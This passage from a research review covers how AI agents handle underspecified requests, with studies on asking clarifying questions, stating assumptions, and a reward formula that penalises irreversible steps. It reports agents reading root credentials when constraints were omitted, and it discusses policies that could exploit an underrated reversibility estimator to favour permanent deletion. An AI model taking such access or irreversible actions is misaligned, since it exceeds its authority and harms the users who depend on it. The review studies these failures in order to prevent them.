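| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
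| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Leaving out the goal prevents agents from finishing a task more often than other omissions do, and the user will probably notice. Leaving out the constraints is more dangerous because the work looks finished. Agents completed the task as often as they did with a complete request, but never within the constraints. For example, in a task about creating a storage bucket, an agent read the root credentials in all three runs when the request omitted the constraints.

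The zero is partly due to the study's design. The scoring still applied limits that the request no longer mentioned, and the researchers put tools for reaching protected material among the useful ones. Even so, a cautious person would probably leave root credentials alone or ask before using them.

Agents asked about missing goals more than six times as often as about missing constraints, probably because an agent can't choose its next step without knowing the goal but can carry on without knowing a constraint. If so, training an agent to state an assumption whenever it gets stuck won't teach it to say "I assumed I may read the credentials." The training data would also need cases where the agent could continue but should ask first or avoid the action.

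Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. To estimate how much replies would help, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete request. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because so few of those runs had asked. The estimate assumes that the user supplies all the missing information.

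The harness also had a large effect on how often the model asked questions. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with OpenClaw. Developers should therefore measure this rate in the harness their users will have, since a rate measured in another harness may not predict it well.

### What asking gains in software work

The benefit of a user's reply is easier to measure in software. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 real bug reports, leaving out details such as error messages. Coding agents received the full report, the short one, or the short one with an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full report.

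Asking raised the share of bugs fixed by up to 74% relative to working from the short report, but the best model that asked still fixed only 46% of them. With asking, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of the performance they had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 reached 54%. The simulated user could also say which files needed changing, which many people who report bugs couldn't do.

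Most models were poor at deciding when to ask questions if asking was optional. The table compares a prompt that allowed questions with one that described them as critical to success.

| Model | Mild prompt: doesn't ask about a short report | Mild prompt: asks about a full report | Strong prompt: doesn't ask about a short report | Strong prompt: asks about a full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
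| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The stronger prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both kinds of report. These models are from 2024 and 2025, but the pattern suggests that the tendency to ask and the ability to detect missing information need separate training.

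*Ask or Assume* (March 2026) supports having the system detect missing information separately from coding. Task completion rose from 61.20% to 69.40% when the two were split. CLARITI, the question-asking model described earlier, also leaves the coding to another agent.

Agents can save the user effort by searching the code before asking questions. The two Claude Sonnet models did this, then asked about four questions per bug to learn what they couldn't find. Qwen asked about six, mostly at once, and sometimes searched for file locations the user had already given it.

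All these comparisons are between asking a question and proceeding without stating any assumptions. Neither study tested a code change that opens with its assumptions, which might do nearly as well as a question because a programmer can discard a bad change.

### Whether stating assumptions is enough

*From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence on how informative stated assumptions are. The paper's agent turns a written brief for a mechanical part into a specification, and a solver then works out where the material should go. Of the 50 briefs, 40 were complete, seven lacked a fact that would change the design, and three were impossible. In one condition, the agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, had tools for building and checking the specification but had to fill any gaps with assumptions. It handled 44 briefs correctly, up from 37 without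 the tools, but delivered six wrong specifications as finished, up from one.

Five of the six wrong specifications contained a note mentioning an assumption, as did 19 of the 41 right ones. So 21% of the 24 specifications with such a note were wrong, compared with one of the 23 without. An engineer who checked only the specifications with notes would read about half of the total and could catch five of the six errors. The notes are therefore useful for deciding what to read first, though most would be false alarms. The agent's closing messages didn't help identify errors, because all 47 mentioned an assumption.

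The check only searched the notes for words such as "assumed". It didn't test whether a note named the choice that was wrong, and no engineer read the notes. The scoring also treated wrong specifications the same whether or not they stated their assumptions, so the experiment can't show how many errors a user would have corrected.

When the agent could ask questions, it handled all 50 briefs correctly. It asked 59 questions, but only 14 were about the seven incomplete briefs. The other 45 were about 26 of the complete briefs, where asking coincided with just one correction. A program holding the reference answers replied every time, so the perfect score is an upper limit on what engineers could expect. With the same tool, Claude Opus 5.5 asked only seven questions and handled 46 briefs correctly.

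Yang and Wang also had the GPT-6.1 Sol agent label the source of each value and ask only about values it had labelled as assumed. This reduced the total to six questions, none about complete briefs, and the agent got 47 outcomes right. On two incomplete briefs, it asked nothing and guessed wrong. Many developers would accept those errors in a draft in exchange for fewer questions. Before a part goes into production, they could require the agent to settle every assumed value that would change the design, though nobody has tested such a rule in this setting.

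*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of a web-browsing agent, with 12 participants each. In the first, the agent worked out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six runs it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and three of the six users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one of them because the agent brought it up. Participants could read the log of the agent's actions throughout, but it was long and repetitive.

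The second study tested three kinds of summary for finished tasks. One listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, such as "no guests" for a museum membership. Six participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. People recognized wrong results 65% of the time with this summary, compared with 52% for a summary with citations and 39% for a flowchart. They also took longest with it. Each summary came with different tasks, and the researchers wrote the lists by hand, so the comparison is only suggestive.

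For the third study, the researchers built these lists of assumptions into a new interface. Participants found errors faster than with the old one, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The interface changed several things at once, so the lists may not have caused the extra confidence. In the second study, though, participants often excused a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a tidy list of assumptions could have a similar effect.

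It would be unwise, then, to assume that the 90% noticing rate from the invented examples applies to every stated assumption in agent work. A long list of assumptions may also hide the one that matters, and one participant suggested ordering them by importance. The agent in these studies already had to get the user's approval for irreversible steps, but four participants in the first study wanted to propose an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting. A confirmation that lets the user change the recipient or the amount would state the assumption and make it easy to correct.

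### Estimating reversibility before committing

An agent needs some way to tell which of its steps are hard to reverse. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, built one for research agents, whose commitments are mostly conclusions they accept too early. The system keeps a graph of the agent's sources, claims, assumptions, plans and drafts, with links showing which depends on which. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, GPT-4o predicts how the graph would change. The system combines three quantities into an irreversibility score:

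$$\text{IRR} = \tfrac{1}{3}(\kappa + \lambda + \gamma)$$

Here κ is how far the conclusion narrows the competing hypotheses, λ is how much conflicting information it would push aside, and γ is how much later work the agent would have to redo if the conclusion proved wrong. A fourth estimate, TC, is how likely further research is to expose a mistake. The agent may commit only if IRR × (1 − TC) is below 0.35.

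Suppose κ is 0.9 and the other two are 0.6, so IRR is 0.7. If TC is 0.6, the risk is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the agent may commit. If TC is 0.2, the risk is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the agent has to gather more evidence, keep several hypotheses open or reword the claim. When later evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion, the system retracts that conclusion and any findings that depend only on it, but keeps findings with independent support.

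The researchers added this method to an existing agent, Open Deep Research, and tested four models on two sets of 100 tasks. The reports recovered 3.6 percentage points more of the reference findings on average, and precision rose by 3.1 points. With GPT-4o, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. When the agent started from its least plausible hypothesis, the share fell from 46.4% to 20.2%. The method added 14% to the running time.

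Abaskohi and colleagues didn't check whether the reversibility estimates were accurate, because neither test set has correct values to compare them with. The results show that the whole system helps, but not that GPT-4o can tell a reversible step from an irreversible one. The experiments also compare committing with gathering more evidence about facts, and none of them involved uncertainty about what a user meant.

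The rule would need changing for emails and payments. TC plays a similar role to *d*, the chance that a misunderstood user notices. An agent that discovers a mistake in a research report can fix it, but noticing a mistaken payment doesn't bring the money back. The rule would still allow the payment if IRR is 1 and TC is 0.9, because the risk is only 0.1.

### Putting the estimate into a reward

A corrected version can extend the earlier formula. Let *I* be the estimated chance that a wrong step can't be undone, and *H* the harm if it can't:

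$$\text{value} = p + (1-p)\big[(1-I)\,d\,(1-r) - I\,H\big] - e$$

In this formula, noticing the mistake helps only if the user can still undo it. The formula reduces to the one for a provisional answer when *I* is 0, and to the earlier case of an irreversible error when *I* is 1.

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old drafts from a shared folder, and the agent is 90% sure which files count as old. As before, *d* is 0.9, *r* is 0.2, *e* is 0.01, *H* is 2, and the penalty for asking a question is 0.1.

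| Response | *I* | Value with the estimate | Value if the reward ignores reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the files to a dated folder and say so | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.962 |
| Ask which files | – | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Delete the files permanently and say so | 0.95 | 0.704 | 0.962 |

Without the estimate, permanent deletion scores as well as moving the files, and both score higher than asking. This can easily happen in training, where the test computer is reset after every run and a program checks only that the right files are gone. Including the estimate makes moving the files the best option and puts deletion well below asking.

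The penalty should apply only when a step goes against what the simulated user meant or breaks a constraint, including an unstated one like those in AM-Bench. If the agent lost two points for every irreversible step, it would ask even before sending an email the user had dictated word for word. Under the formula, sending that email is worth 0.96 at 99% confidence, more than the 0.90 for asking. The developer should also omit the penalty wherever the simulation already scores the damage, so that the same harm isn't counted twice.

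Abaskohi and colleagues get their estimate from a prompt. They didn't train with it, and they leave learned versions to future work. They cite 2021 research on reversibility in reinforcement learning by Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues, which estimated whether an agent could undo its actions in an environment. It is unclear whether anyone has used such an estimate to train a language model on underspecified requests.

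Anyone who tries it should expect the policy to find steps that the estimator underrates. If the estimator gave permanent deletion an *I* of 0.2, deleting would be worth 0.908, more than asking. The developer could set *I* to 1 by rule for tools that send, pay or permanently delete, and use the estimator only for the rest. Many of those other steps can be checked directly by letting the agent act on a copy of the system, then having a program try to restore the previous state using only the tools the user would have. The share of successful restorations would provide the correct values that the research-agent tests lacked.
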